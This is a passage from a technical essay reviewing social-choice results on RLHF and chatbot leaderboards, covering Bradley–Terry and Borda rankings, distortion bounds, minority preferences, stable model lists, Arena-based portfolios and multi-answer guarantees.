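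- Pairwise majority consistency: if some set of weights produces a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, the fit returns that ranking.

They prove that the Bradley–Terry fit can violate both, even if every annotator gives a complete ranking. The same is true of a large family of similar methods that penalise disagreements with annotators using a convex function (one whose slope never decreases).

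Surprisingly, a method can overrule a unanimous preference. The proof shows how by constructing an example with two features, called detail and warmth here. Answer a has a detail of 2 and a warmth of 1, answer b has 1 and 1, and answer c has 0 and 0. Suppose that 60% of annotators like detail and like warmth three times as much, so they rank the answers a, b, c. The other 40% dislike detail and don't care about warmth, so they rank them c, b, a.

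Every contest is now 60 to 40, and the best Bradley–Terry fit spaces the three scores evenly. The amounts of detail are also evenly spaced, at 2, 1 and 0, so the fit gives detail a positive weight and warmth a weight of zero, although most people care mainly about warmth.

We now add a near-copy of each answer with slightly less detail, and make the copy of c very slightly warmer as well. Everyone prefers this copy to c, the majority because it is warmer and the minority because it is less detailed. But the fit hardly changes and still gives detail a positive weight and warmth almost none, so it scores the copy below c.

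Ge and colleagues tried fitting only the majority's verdict on each pair. This restores majority consistency, but they prove that no method relying only on those verdicts can guarantee Pareto optimality in this setting, which means never ranking an answer above one that everybody prefers to it. They then designed a rule that meets both requirements. Among the answers that some set of weights can put first, it gives first place to the one that wins the most majority contests, and it fills the other places in the same way.

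In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, a one-page summary of this work, Micha (2025), one of its contributors, suggests reconsidering the standard algorithm when preferences are diverse. The proof is fairly weak support for that, because c and its copy are almost identical in the construction, so ranking them wrongly does little harm, and the theorem does not bound the size of such mistakes. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they did not set out to outperform existing methods.

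The failure of Pareto optimality also comes from the limited scorer. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that if every option has its own free score, the Bradley–Terry fit respects unanimous preferences, at least when all pairs are compared equally often. A large neural network falls between the limited scorer and free scores because it can learn new features as well as new weights. Majority consistency can fail even with free scores, as in the example with A, B and C.

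### Counting majorities instead of votes

A developer who wants the Condorcet winner to come first can keep the Bradley–Terry fit and change the labels. Xiao and colleagues propose collecting several labels for each pair and replacing them all with the majority's choice, so that a 60–40 split becomes 100–0. They prove that the fitted scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks each option by how many others it beats by majority vote.

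This follows from the Borda equivalence. After the replacement, every win probability is 0 or 1, so an option's average win probability is simply the share of its rivals that it beats. In the example, A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so the order is A, B, C. (A now never loses, so the fit needs the penalty on large scores to give finite values.)

Xiao and colleagues use this to explain why RLHF works well despite its theoretical faults. They argue that developers usually collect only one label per pair to save money. With one label, the win probability is already 0 or 1, so the ordinary, unmodified fit follows the Copeland rule. An answer that beats all the others in the labels therefore gets the highest score.

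However, the "majority" in this argument is a single person. Suppose that a different annotator, drawn at random, judges each of the three pairs in the example. A, the population's Condorcet winner, wins both of its contests and comes first alone with a probability of only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. B wins both of its contests with probability 0.4, and otherwise the labels form a cycle. A real reward model also learns from many similar pairs labelled by different people. It has to average their conflicting labels, which brings it back towards a Borda count.

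The Copeland rule also ignores the size of each majority. In the example, B's unanimous win over C counts the same as A's 60–40 win over B. Noise or a tie button can make the win probabilities partly reflect the strength of preferences, but the rule discards this information unless it changes which model has the majority.

Xiao and colleagues recognise that a chatbot that always gives the majority's preferred answer ignores the minority. They suggest that if three people prefer one answer and two prefer another, the chatbot should give the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40%. A chatbot can do this because it writes a new answer each time, but a company that must release one model cannot split its choice between models in this way.

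### What a single score does well

The Copeland rule needs many labels when contests are close. A model's score changes by a whole win when its win rate against another model crosses 50%, and telling a 51% win rate from an even split takes about 20,000 labels. An error of one percentage point in that win rate would barely affect a Borda score.

On a leaderboard with many models, a model's average win rate is much more precise than its win rate against any one opponent. If 100 models have 1,000 votes each, there are 50,000 votes in total, because every vote involves two models. These votes are spread over 4,950 pairs, so each pair gets about ten, and its win rate has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points. A Copeland ranking would treat each of these noisy results as a clear win or loss. A model's average win rate uses all 1,000 of its votes, so its margin of error is only about 3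 points.

A Bradley–Terry fit can also estimate results for pairs of models that were never compared. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* describes a direct way to estimate Borda scores, which adds half a win to each side of every pair and then averages the win rates. Each model in a pair that was never compared therefore gets a 50% win rate. If a strong model has been compared only with other strong models and won half the time, this method gives it a score of 0.5, although it would probably beat most of the weaker ones. The Bradley–Terry fit avoids this mistake by inferring the missing results from how the model's opponents did against other models. It needs enough comparisons to connect the models, but not votes on every pair.

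Inferring missing results from the scores is reliable if people mostly agree about which models are strong. A model that beats B then also does better than B against the other models, so the Borda and majority orders are the same. If users fall into groups with opposite preferences, the missing results may be quite different from what the scores suggest.

To check whether a single score per model fits the comparisons, a developer can hide some comparisons and see how well the scores predict them. Huang and colleagues did this with AI judges. After they removed prompts with many contradictory verdicts, the Bradley–Terry scores predicted the hidden comparisons no worse than each pair's raw win rate did. Removing those prompts made the test easier, because a single score per model cannot represent contradictory verdicts. A developer could run the same check on human votes without removing any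 prompts.

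## When the winning model is not the best on average

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a company that builds a chatbot to help high-school students apply to college. The company trains it with RLHF on customers' feedback, including whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. Most customers are well-off and would slightly rather read something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. Most users get slightly better answers, but poorer students lose information they rely on to work out how to afford college.

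The company is hypothetical, but the case has the same structure as the 80/20 example, in which the majority prefers A by 0.1 and the minority prefers B by 0.8. With these utilities, B is better on average if more than a ninth of the population prefers it, since the two models tie at exactly a ninth (1/9 × 0.8 = 8/9 × 0.1). But B wins a noiseless vote only if more than half the population prefers it, so if the share is between a ninth and a half, B loses the vote despite being better on average.

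Part of the trouble is that the company's customers are richer than students in general. Recruiting a representative sample would correct that, but low-income students would still lose the vote unless they were a majority. (A chatbot that asked about family income could serve both groups. The example assumes that it treats everyone alike.)

### Percentiles instead of utilities

RLHF and leaderboards both rank options by Borda score, at least when every pair has equal weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues rewrite this score in a form that explains why strong preferences count for so little. For one person, a model's percentile is the share of models that give her less utility, with ties counting half. If people choose without noise,

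Borda score of a model = average of its percentile over the annotator population.

To see why, suppose each person compares the model with every model on the list, including itself, which counts as a tie. The share of these comparisons that the model wins is its percentile for that person, and the average of its percentiles over people is its Borda score. (Including the model itself moves every score towards 1/2 but doesn't change the order.) Average utility is the average of the utilities themselves, without converting them to percentiles.

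The conversion can change the winner, as in this example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, on a wider scale than before:

| | Model D | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 60% of people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 30% of people | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 10% of people | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Average percentile | 57% | 60% | 33% |

Model D has more than twice the average utility of E, but E has the higher Borda score. For the largest group of annotators, D's utility is 7 higher than E's and E's is 1 higher than F's, but both gaps count for the same 33 percentile points in the Borda score.

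A Borda count can choose the wrong model even when every majority favours the model with the higher average utility, as it does here. D beats both E and F by 60 to 40, but E wins the count because it beats F by 90 to 10.

With many models, the conversion mostly compresses the extremes. Suppose one person's utilities for the models follow a bell curve. A model that improves from average to one standard deviation above average gains 34 percentile points in that person's ranking, but a model that improves from two standard deviations above average to three gains only 2. The same happens at the bottom, so a disastrous model scores only slightly lower than a poor one.

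Compression can also favour an option that few people value highly. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about summary length. A third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third have the reverse preferences. The rest value a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries both average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, but medium summaries win two thirds of noiseless comparisons against either. With Bradley–Terry noise at β = 1, they still win, but only 50.3% of the time.

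*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this kind of averaging may help explain why some chatbots feel like "the safe average", even without explicit safety training. This prediction is based on mathematics rather than measurements.

### When the two rankings agree

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that Borda scores sometimes do rank models by average utility. Write each person's utility for a model as the model's average plus that person's deviation from it. The two rankings agree if the deviations are independent from one model to the next and have the same distribution for every model. (There is also a mild technical condition, which normal and uniform deviations satisfy.)

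The proof compares two models, one with a higher average than the other. Against any third model, the better one wins at least as often as the other, because it has the same spread of deviations around a higher average. When the two are compared directly, the better one wins more than half the time, because the difference between their deviations is equally likely to favour either. The better model therefore has a higher average win probability.

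The 80/20 example breaks both conditions. Model A's deviations are +0.1 for the majority and −0.4 for the minority, while B's are −0.08 and +0.32. The two models' deviations have different distributions, and anyone who likes A more than average likes B less than average.

Real models probably break the conditions too. A model that specialises in code divides people more than a general one, so its deviations are larger. Two versions of the same model share a style, so a person who likes one tends to like the other. But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary, so the rankings can still agree.

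### Why no counting rule can fix this

A different voting rule can't reliably fix this, because noiseless labels don't record how strongly people prefer one model to another. For instance, the minority's utilities in the 80/20 example could instead be 0.45 for A and 0.50 for B, with the majority's unchanged.

| | Utility of A | Utility of B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of people, both versions | 0.6 | 0.5 | A |
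| 20% of people, original version | 0.1 | 0.9 | B |
| 20% of people, new version | 0.45 | 0.50 | B |
| Average utility, original version | 0.50 | 0.58 | |
| Average utility, new version | 0.57 | 0.50 | |

A still gets 80% of the labels, but A is now the better model on average. Any deterministic rule that uses only the labels therefore picks the wrong model in one of the two versions. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this limit applies to every deterministic method that learns from noiseless comparisons, even with unlimited labels on every pair. A coin toss would pick the wrong model half the time in each version.

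Noise helps to distinguish these two populations. At β = 10, A wins 58% of comparisons in the original version and 66% in the new one. But other pairs of populations remain indistinguishable. At a β of about 4.9, A wins exactly half of its comparisons in the original version. If we swap the names of the two models, so that 80% of people prefer B by 0.1 and the rest prefer A by 0.8, A still wins half of its comparisons but is now the better model on average.

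Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If each person's probability of choosing a model changes continuously with the gap in utility, no method that uses only anonymous labels is guaranteed to rank models by average utility more reliably than chance. A developer can do better by assuming more about how preferences vary. For example, *The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes a method that recovers the direction of average utility under assumptions it calls less restrictive than those needed to identify each type of user.

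### How much a rule can lose

A rule that picks the wrong model does little harm if its choice is nearly as good as the best one. Gölz and colleagues measure the harm as a ratio:

loss = average utility of the best model / average utility of the model the rule picks.

A rule that picks A in the original 80/20 example has a loss of 0.58/0.50 = 1.16. A rule's distortion is its largest loss across all populations with utilities between 0 and 1. Gölz and colleagues assume that everyone follows the Bradley–Terry formula with the same β and that the developer has unlimited comparisons, so none of the loss comes from a shortage of data.

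They prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

k = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many models. A Borda count can do worse than this, but never worse than k².

| β | Lowest distortion any rule can guarantee (k) | Upper limit for a Borda count (k²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The exact figure for a Borda count is unknown. Gölz and colleagues show that for large β it is at least about β, which is twice the best possible figure.

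An example with β = 5 shows where k comes from. Suppose one of many models is special. A minority of 19.9% has utility 1 for the special model and 0 for the others. Everyone else has utility 0 for the special model and 0.1 for each of the others. The minority chooses the special model 99.3% of the time, so a stronger preference could barely raise that rate. The majority chooses it 37.8% of the time, so the special model wins 50% of its comparisons overall.

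The ordinary models also win half of their comparisons with each other, so the special model can't be identified from the labels. With many models, any rule will almost certainly fail to choose it. The special model has an average utility of 0.199 and the others have 0.080, a loss of 2.48. If the majority's 0.1 shrinks towards zero, and the minority shrinks to keep the votes even, the loss rises towards 2.53. This limit is the slope of the logistic curve at its midpoint divided by its average slope over gaps from 0 to 1.

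The limit for a Borda count follows from the same two slopes. Write U for a model's average utility. Because the logistic curve is never steeper than in the middle, any two models x and y satisfy

U(x)/k − U(y) ≤ (4/β) × (win probability of x over y − 1/2) ≤ U(x) − U(y)/k.

Let w be the Borda winner, b the best model, and R the average utility of the whole field. Now average these inequalities over all the opponents:

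1. The winner's Borda score is at least 1/2, so U(w) ≥ R/k, or R ≤ k × U(w).
2. The winner's Borda score is also at least as high as b's, so U(w) − R/k ≥ U(b)/k − R. Rearranging gives U(b) ≤ k × U(w) + (k − 1) × R.
3. Replacing R with its upper limit from the first step gives U(b) ≤ k² × U(w).

These limits rise with β, and without noise the distortion of a Borda count is infinite.

Gölz and colleagues suggest a β of about 4.6, the value at which a person with utilities of 1 and 0 for two models picks the worse one 1% of the time. At this β, k is 2.34, which they consider a reasonable worst-case guarantee. A maximal lottery achieves it, while the limit for a Borda count at the same β is 5.5.

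Ratios also depend on where the scale starts. Adding 0.5 to every utility in the example would not change anyone's choices, and the special model would still be better by 0.12 on average, but the loss would fall from 2.48 to 1.20. A large distortion is easiest to produce when most models are worth almost nothing to most people, which is probably not true of today's leading chatbots.

### When the model has to stay close to a reference

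A leaderboard is only used to pick a winner, but RLHF also penalises a language model for drifting from the version it started from, called the reference model. Gölz and colleagues prove that this restriction can make the distortion grow exponentially with β.

The following example adapts their construction to β = 5. There are three possible answers to a prompt.

| | Answer a | Answer b | Answer c |
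|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 97% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 3% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.194 | 0.030 | 0.970 |
| Win probability against c | 3.2% | 3.6% | – |

Suppose answer c appears in the comparison data 200 times as often as a or b. Answer b has a few devoted supporters, so it beats c slightly more often than a does. Answer a beats b in 71% of direct comparisons, but these are so rare that they hardly affect the reward model's fit, so the model scores b above a.

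This would do no harm if the language model could learn to write c, which has the highest score and the highest average utility. But suppose the reference model almost never writes c and splits its answers evenly between a and b. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which rises steeply if the trained model often gives an answer that the reference model very rarely gave. Moving from an even split between a and b to always writing one of them raises the divergence by only log 2. If the divergence is limited to log 2, the choice is effectively between a and b, and training leads the model to write b, whose average utility is less than a sixth of a's.

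At β = 10, a minority of 0.02% is enough, and a similar example has a loss of about 500, but c must appear more than 20,000 times as often as the other answers. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when answers appear in the data as often as the reference model writes them. The example wouldn't work then, because c would be rare in the data too.

They also prove that if developers don't choose the two answers in each pair independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit, whatever β is. The same results apply to DPO because it is equivalent to RLHF in their analysis. They also worry about Arena because it shows some pairs more often than others, but Arena's reweighting should preserve the k² limit for the corrected ranking.

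### How often the rankings differ in practice

A worst-case result proves that at least one population produces a large loss, but it doesn't show how common such populations are. There is little evidence on typical cases, partly because measuring the loss requires utilities that nobody can observe.

Shirali and colleagues compared the Borda ranking with the ranking by average utility, using Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They treated each question's possible answers as the competing options and grouped respondents by political leaning. They then estimated each group's utilities from the share that chose each answer, taking a larger share to mean a higher utility. The two rankings matched in most cases, which the researchers suggest may be because the groups often gave similar answers.

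One exception was a question put to 5,101 people about how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The four options ran from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The third option won the Borda count, although it was the second or third choice of each political group. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility and was the first choice of Republicans, who made up 45% of the respondents.

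The Borda ranking also depended on how often each option appeared in the comparisons, which doesn't affect average utility. Shirali and colleagues found that changing these frequencies could reorder the options in 306 of 1,519 questions, or 20%, and change the top option in 136. In half of the 306 questions, moving less than 23% of the appearances from some options to others was enough to change the order.

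These surveys are only indirect evidence about chatbots. The method also treats all disagreement within a political group as noise. If many Republicans disagree strongly with each other about electric cars, the estimated utilities and the ranking used as the standard are both wrong.

Simulated annotators avoid this problem because the researchers choose their utilities. Shirali and colleagues simulated three equally common types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, and used them to relabel a public dataset of chatbot answers. A standard reward model trained on the anonymous labels ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as average utility. Training on labels that all three types agreed on raised this to 93.9%, so ignoring the differences between users probably accounted for less than half of the errors in this set-up. However, the three types differed only about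 length, which is a mild form of disagreement.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a sharper conflict, between helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained reward models on the Anthropic dataset, using either a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness labels or harmlessness labels alone. They then tested the models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The model trained on mixed labels scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness alone. The researchers attribute this to the Borda count, under which a very helpful answer can score well even if it is dangerous. The result fits the theory, but without a measure of utility it can't show that the harmful answers were worse on average.

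Researchers disagree about how worrying the theory is. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of the field, lists a 2026 paper whose title calls RLHF "a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

### Is average utility the right standard?

In all of these results, a rule fails if it picks a model with lower average utility. One objection is that this standard requires comparing utilities between people. The labels don't contain enough information to determine how to do this, because a careful annotator with little at stake can produce the same data as a hasty one with a lot at stake.

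The choice of utility scale can decide which model wins. Suppose a developer rescales each person's utilities so that their favourite model is worth 1 and their least favourite 0. With two models, a model's average utility is then its noiseless win probability, and A wins the 80/20 example by 0.8 to 0.2. Someone who believes in one person, one vote could therefore accept average utility in principle but insist on this scale, so that nobody's preferences count for more than anyone else's. A Borda count treats people equally in a similar way, because it gives everyone with a strict ranking the same evenly spaced set of percentiles.

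Supporters of average utility reply that it also treats people equally, since a gain of 0.1 counts the same whoever receives it. The poorer students in the Pell Grant example have more influence only because they have more to lose. *The Sign Estimator* defends average utility as consistent with how economists analyse welfare, and argues that the Borda count is less intuitive and lacks a strong justification from basic principles.

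Shirali and colleagues offer a more technical argument. Comparisons depend only on differences in utility, so adding a constant to all of one person's utilities leaves her choices unchanged. A sensible standard should not depend on that constant, but a rule that picks the model whose worst-off user has the higher utility does. If Ann's utility is 0.2 for model A and 0.4 for model B, and Ben's is 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B, the rule picks B. Adding 0.3 to both of Ann's utilities makes it pick A, although nobody's preferences have changed. The average utility of A is 0.05 higher than that of B in both cases.

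Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, the only standards that pass this test are weighted sums of people's utilities, and they consider equal weights the natural choice. But the proof covers only standards that evaluate each option independently of the others. As they acknowledge, the Borda count also passes the test but falls outside the proof because it evaluates each option relative to the others. They also assume that the noise in people's choices puts their utility gaps on a common scale, which the first objection disputes.

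Average utility also gives great power to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. An example from Shirali and colleagues illustrates the case both for and against using average utility. Ninety per cent of people slightly prefer one answer, giving it a utility of 1 against 0.5 for the alternative. The other 10% find it offensive and give it −10 against 0.5. The answer wins 56.0% of comparisons at β = 1, but its average utility is −0.1, compared with 0.5 for the alternative.

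The result depends on how offended the minority is. If they valued the answer at −3 instead of −10, its average utility would be 0.6 and it would be the better choice, but its win probability would barely change, from 56.0% to 56.3%. Whether the minority should prevail also depends on what the answer contains. Many people would side with the minority if the answer were a racist joke, but not if it were an accurate account of evolution. The average utility would be the same in both cases if the numbers were the same. A developer who gives more weight to strong feelings also gives people a reason to exaggerate them, which a simple vote between two models does not.

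A different objection is that an average can hide a group that does badly. Suppose that one model gives 90% of people a utility of 0.7 and the rest zero, while another gives everyone 0.6. The first has the higher average, 0.63, but many people would choose the second. Shirali and colleagues accept that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight, and call the choice of standard a social and policy question. Gölz and colleagues describe high average utility as "necessary, but not sufficient" for serving a varied population, though anyone who prefers the second model here would dispute that it is necessary. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines the same concern, and whether a developer can achieve the best possible distortion within many overlapping groups of users at once, as well as in the population as a whole.

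## Minorities left without a model they like, and choosing several models

If a developer can release only one model, it may have to give everyone else a worse one to serve a small group that would otherwise get nothing useful. But many companies offer several models, and many people use leaderboards to find a few worth trying. A short list can include a model for the small group without removing anyone else's favourite, so it makes sense to judge the list by whether each person can find a good model on it.

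By that test, a list can fail even if it consists of the models with the highest average utilities.

### Two populations with the same votes

Haghtalab and colleagues construct two populations that rank six models, A to F, from best to worst:

| Population | Rankings |
|---|---|
| First | 60% ABCDEF, 40% FEDCBA |
| Second | 10% each: ABCFDE, CBDFEA, CDAFBE, AEBFDC, BEDFAC, ADEFCB, ADEFBC, BCEFAD, BCEFDA, ACDFEB |

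In both populations, each of the six models A to F beats every model after it in the alphabet by 60 to 40. Because all 15 pairwise results are the same in the two populations, a Bradley–Terry fit gives both the same ranking: A, B, C, D, E, F.

Everyone in the second population ranks A, B or C first, so anyone who tries the top three models will find their favourite among them. In the first population, the top three are the three models that 40% of people like least.

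The models with the highest average utilities can still leave some people without a model they like. Suppose that each person's utilities fall in equal steps from 1 for her favourite to 0 for her least favourite. Average utility then equals the Borda score, so A, B and C have the three highest averages in both populations. But if each person uses whichever of the three she likes best, average utility is 1 in the second population and only 0.76 in the first.

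Replacing C with F would raise the first population's figure to 1, since the 60% still have A and the 40% now have F. In the second population, where everyone ranks F fourth, the same change would lower the figure from 1 to 0.94. A developer who has only the win rates cannot tell whether to make the change.

Asking the people who compared F with A to also compare F with B would distinguish the two populations. In both populations, 40% prefer F to A. In the first, all of these people also prefer F to B, and in the second, none of them do.

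### Local stability

Haghtalab and colleagues borrow a standard from research on electing committees. A set of k models is locally stable if, for every model outside the set, at most 1/k of people prefer that model to everything in the set. There is one place in the set for every 1/k of the population, so a group larger than that which agrees on a missing model has a reasonable claim to a place. A ranking is locally stable if, for every k, its top k models form a locally stable set.

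With three places, the threshold is one third. In the first population, 40% prefer F to all of A, B and C, so the leaderboard's top three fail. Only sets that contain both A and F pass, because each is the favourite of more than a third of people. In the second population, nobody prefers a model outside the top three to all three of them, so the top three pass.

A longer list makes the failure worse. The leaderboard puts F last, so its top five still leave out the favourite of 40% of people, twice the 20% threshold. With two places the threshold is 50%, so A and B pass, even though they are the two models the minority likes least.

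Sometimes no set passes. Suppose each half of a population has four models that it prefers to all others. Within each half, a quarter of people rank their four models PQRS, a quarter QRSP, a quarter RSPQ and a quarter SPQR. Any set of three includes at most one model from one of the halves. If that model is P, three quarters of that half prefer S to it, which is 37.5% of the whole population and more than a third. The same happens with Q, R or S.

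Haghtalab and colleagues therefore aim for approximate local stability, in which at most γ/k of people prefer any one model outside a set of k models to every model in it. Exact local stability corresponds to a γ of 1. The leaderboard's top three models in the first population have a γ of 1.2.

### How to find a stable set

The method of Haghtalab and colleagues adapts an earlier algorithm, called iterated rounding, that needed everyone's complete ranking. It fills the k places in rounds:

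1. Find a lottery over sets of k/2 models that is close to locally stable on average, counting both the draw of the set and the draw of the person. Unlike a single stable set, such a lottery always exists.
2. Choose the set from this lottery that satisfies the most people. A person counts as satisfied if her favourite in the chosen set is at least as good for her as her favourite in about a quarter of the sets the lottery might have drawn.
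3. Put the satisfied people aside and repeat for the rest with half as many places, until the list is full.

Ignoring sampling error, at most a quarter of the remaining people are still unsatisfied after each round. The first round has k/2 places, so in an ideal result at most 2/k of people would prefer any one missing model. The lenient definition of satisfaction raises this limit fourfold, to 8/k. The second round has half as many places, which doubles the limit, but it applies to at most a quarter of the population, so it adds 4/k. Each later round adds half as much as the one before, so the total never exceeds 16/k.

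This guarantee is weak for short lists. For ten places, 16/k is 160%, and it drops below 100% only for lists of more than 16 places. To produce a whole ranking, the researchers build lists of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more places and join them together, which multiplies the limit by four. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for a leaderboard of 20 models, and the practical case for the method has to come from experiments.

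The number of comparisons per person grows roughly in proportion to k and only slowly with the number of models. That is useful for a site with 400 models, where a complete ranking would take each person nearly 2,900 comparisons. With 20 models, a complete ranking takes a little over 60, which may well be fewer than the new method needs, because its formula divides k by the square of the permitted error. Either way, that is a lot of comparisons for a volunteer who came for help with an email. The site would also have to choose each pair based on the person's earlier answers, and the method assumes that those answers never contradict each other.

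### What happened on simulated Arena users

The method selects its own questions, so Haghtalab and colleagues could not run it on votes Arena had already collected and simulated users instead. They took the 20 highest-ranked models and the 20 largest prompt categories in a public Arena dataset, and fitted a separate Bradley–Terry ranking to each category. Each category became a cluster of simulated users, sized in proportion to its number of comparisons.

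Each user's ranking is a random variation on her cluster's ranking. The more pairs of models it orders differently from the cluster's ranking, the less likely it is. A number φ between 0 and 1 controls how much rankings vary within a cluster. Users in a cluster nearly all agree when φ is near 0, and their rankings are almost random when it is near 1.

At φ = 0.1, the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking failed the test for the top four and the top five, because more than a quarter of the simulated users preferred the same missing model to all of the top four, and more than a fifth preferred the same missing model to all of the top five. At φ = 0.5, only the top five failed. At φ = 0.9, no list failed, because no large group agreed on a missing model. The full method and a simpler version that adds one model at a time passed at every length and every φ. The simpler version did slightly better but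 has no comparable guarantee.

So the ordinary ranking failed at only two lengths, and only when users within a category largely agreed. The clusters also represent kinds of prompt rather than kinds of people. A programmer who also writes poems belongs to two of them, and might happily use a different model for each task. HUMAINE's age groups would match the people in the theory more closely, but its published rankings do not show how many individuals prefer a missing model to every model on a short list.

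### Small portfolios

A more direct approach is to choose a few models that together suit as many people as possible. In the first population above, A suits 60% of people and F suits the rest, so these two models give everyone their favourite, which the leaderboard's top five do not.

Moondra and colleagues applied this idea to 89,193 decisive Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. They fitted 389 rankings, one to all the votes and the others to groups of at least 50 votes, such as German prompts or Portuguese prompts about mathematics. Rankings differed greatly between languages. Grok 4 came third overall but last in the Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hausa.

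Moondra and colleagues say that a ranking covers a vote if it gave the actual winner a high enough probability of winning. A greedy algorithm first picks the ranking that covers the most votes, then the one that covers the most of the remaining votes, and so on. Five rankings covered over 96% of votes, while the single global ranking covered 21% at the same threshold. They conclude that the vast majority of users fall into one of five clusters of preferences.

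The 96% is poor evidence for that, because a vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings predicted it. A ranking with widely spaced scores and its exact reverse would together cover every decisive vote, even if people had voted at random. When the required probability was 65%, the algorithm's five rankings came from Thai prompts, Dutch creativity prompts, Japanese mathematics, Arabic code, and Romanian prompts that need domain knowledge. These seem unlikely to describe five types of user around the world. Small groups also tend to produce widely spaced scores by chance, since 52 models form 1,326 pairs and a group may have as few as 50 votes.

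People need a model to use rather than a ranking, so the team also built portfolios of models. Each vote compares only two models, so they estimated how the same voter would have judged the other 50. They gave more weight to the rankings that had predicted her vote well, then used the weighted rankings to calculate each model's chance of being at least as good for her as the one she voted for. A model covers the vote if that chance is at least 80%. The table shows the share of votes covered by the top of the global ranking and by portfolios based on two algorithms, the greedy one and an integer program that searches for the smallest possible set of rankings.

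| Number of models | Global ranking | Integer program | Greedy algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6% | 16.2% | 29.5% |
| 3 | 12.1% | 26.9% | 46.8% |
| 6 | 20.9% | 39.3% | 61.1% |
| 10 | 34.5% | 51.9% | 73.5% |

These columns are probably not comparable. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the first model in both the global ranking and the integer program's portfolio, yet it covers 10.6% of votes in one column and 16.2% in the other. It should cover the same share of the same votes, so the estimates seem to depend on which rankings the team used. This difference may account for part of the portfolios' advantage.

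Comparisons within a column are safer. Three of the global top six are versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The second version adds only 0.7 percentage points to the coverage of the first, while OpenAI's o3, in fourth place, adds 4.2. The greedy algorithm's six models come from five companies. Ranking by average score does not exclude near-copies, since two versions of a popular model will both score well, but a person who dislikes one will probably dislike the other.

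Moondra and colleagues also treat every vote as a separate user, because the data don't identify voters. A person who liked Gemini's answer about a recipe and Claude's answer about a contract counts as two users who need different models.

### Several answers to one prompt

Variety can also come from a single model that writes several answers and lets the user pick one. Cai and Zheng prove that a model writing k answers can guarantee a win rate of at least k/(k+1) against any rival that writes one answer, and that no method can guarantee more. The guarantee is 50% for one answer, 67% for two, 75% for three and 90% for nine.

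1. Draw k + 1 answers independently from the same model. Each is equally likely to be the one a person likes best, so the chance that she prefers one particular answer to all the others is at most 1/(k+1).
2. Now imagine a game with k + 1 players, in which each player decides how often to write each possible answer and tries to write the one that the person likes best. The game treats all players alike, so it has an equilibrium in which they all use the same mixture of answers and none of them can gain by changing it.
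3. Let k of the players be the model's k answers, and let the last player be the rival. The rival wins at most 1/(k+1) of the time with the shared mixture, and changing the mixture doesn't help, so the k answers hold it off at least k/(k+1) of the time.

No method can guarantee more. Suppose there are very many possible answers and everyone ranks them in an independent random order. For any given answer left out of the k on offer, each person then has a 1/(k+1) chance of preferring it to all k.

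The result is closely related to local stability. On average, at most 1/(k+1) of people prefer any one missing answer to every answer offered, a slightly stricter bound than 1/k. A model can always meet this bound because it draws its answers at random, whereas a leaderboard has to be one fixed list.

Extra answers add almost nothing if they are all the same. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model toward a maximal lottery, a random choice that wins at least half the time against any alternative. When one answer beats every other by majority vote, the model learns to produce only that answer. If the letters in the first population stood for answers instead of models, it would produce A every time, and 40% of people would prefer F to A whether they saw one copy of A or ten. If the majority were 51% instead of 60%, A's win rate against F would be 51%, however many copies people saw.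 Cai and Zheng prove that there are populations in which this method's guaranteed win rate stays as close to 50% as one likes, however many answers are produced. They expect a similar problem with RLHF, which can also settle on the majority's preferred answer.

A simple alternative is to choose between A and F by a fair coin toss for each answer. With three answers, a person gets none from her favourite model only if all three tosses pick the other one, which happens one time in eight. No rival answer can therefore win more than 12.5% of the time, compared with 40% against three copies of A.

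Cai and Zheng show that a model with the best guaranteed win rate for three answers is guaranteed only 25% if it writes just one, compared with 50% for a model trained to write one answer. Against a rival that draws ℓ answers from a fixed mixture, the best possible guarantee for a model that writes k answers is k/(k+ℓ), so the advantage disappears, at 50%, when both write the same number.

### Whether competition supplies variety

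If companies have their own reasons to serve different groups, nobody has to design a varied list of models. Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Market Games for Generative Models*, study a market in which each platform picks one model from a common pool, and each user goes to the platform whose model suits her best, choosing at random if there is a tie. A platform earns its share of users multiplied by how well its model serves them.

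In the 80/20 example from the opening section, when one of two platforms offers A, the other attracts only the minority if it offers B, and earns 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. If it also offers A, the two share the whole population and it earns half of A's average utility of 0.50, which is 0.25. Both platforms therefore offer A, and the average utility is 0.50. It would be 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66 if one of them offered B.

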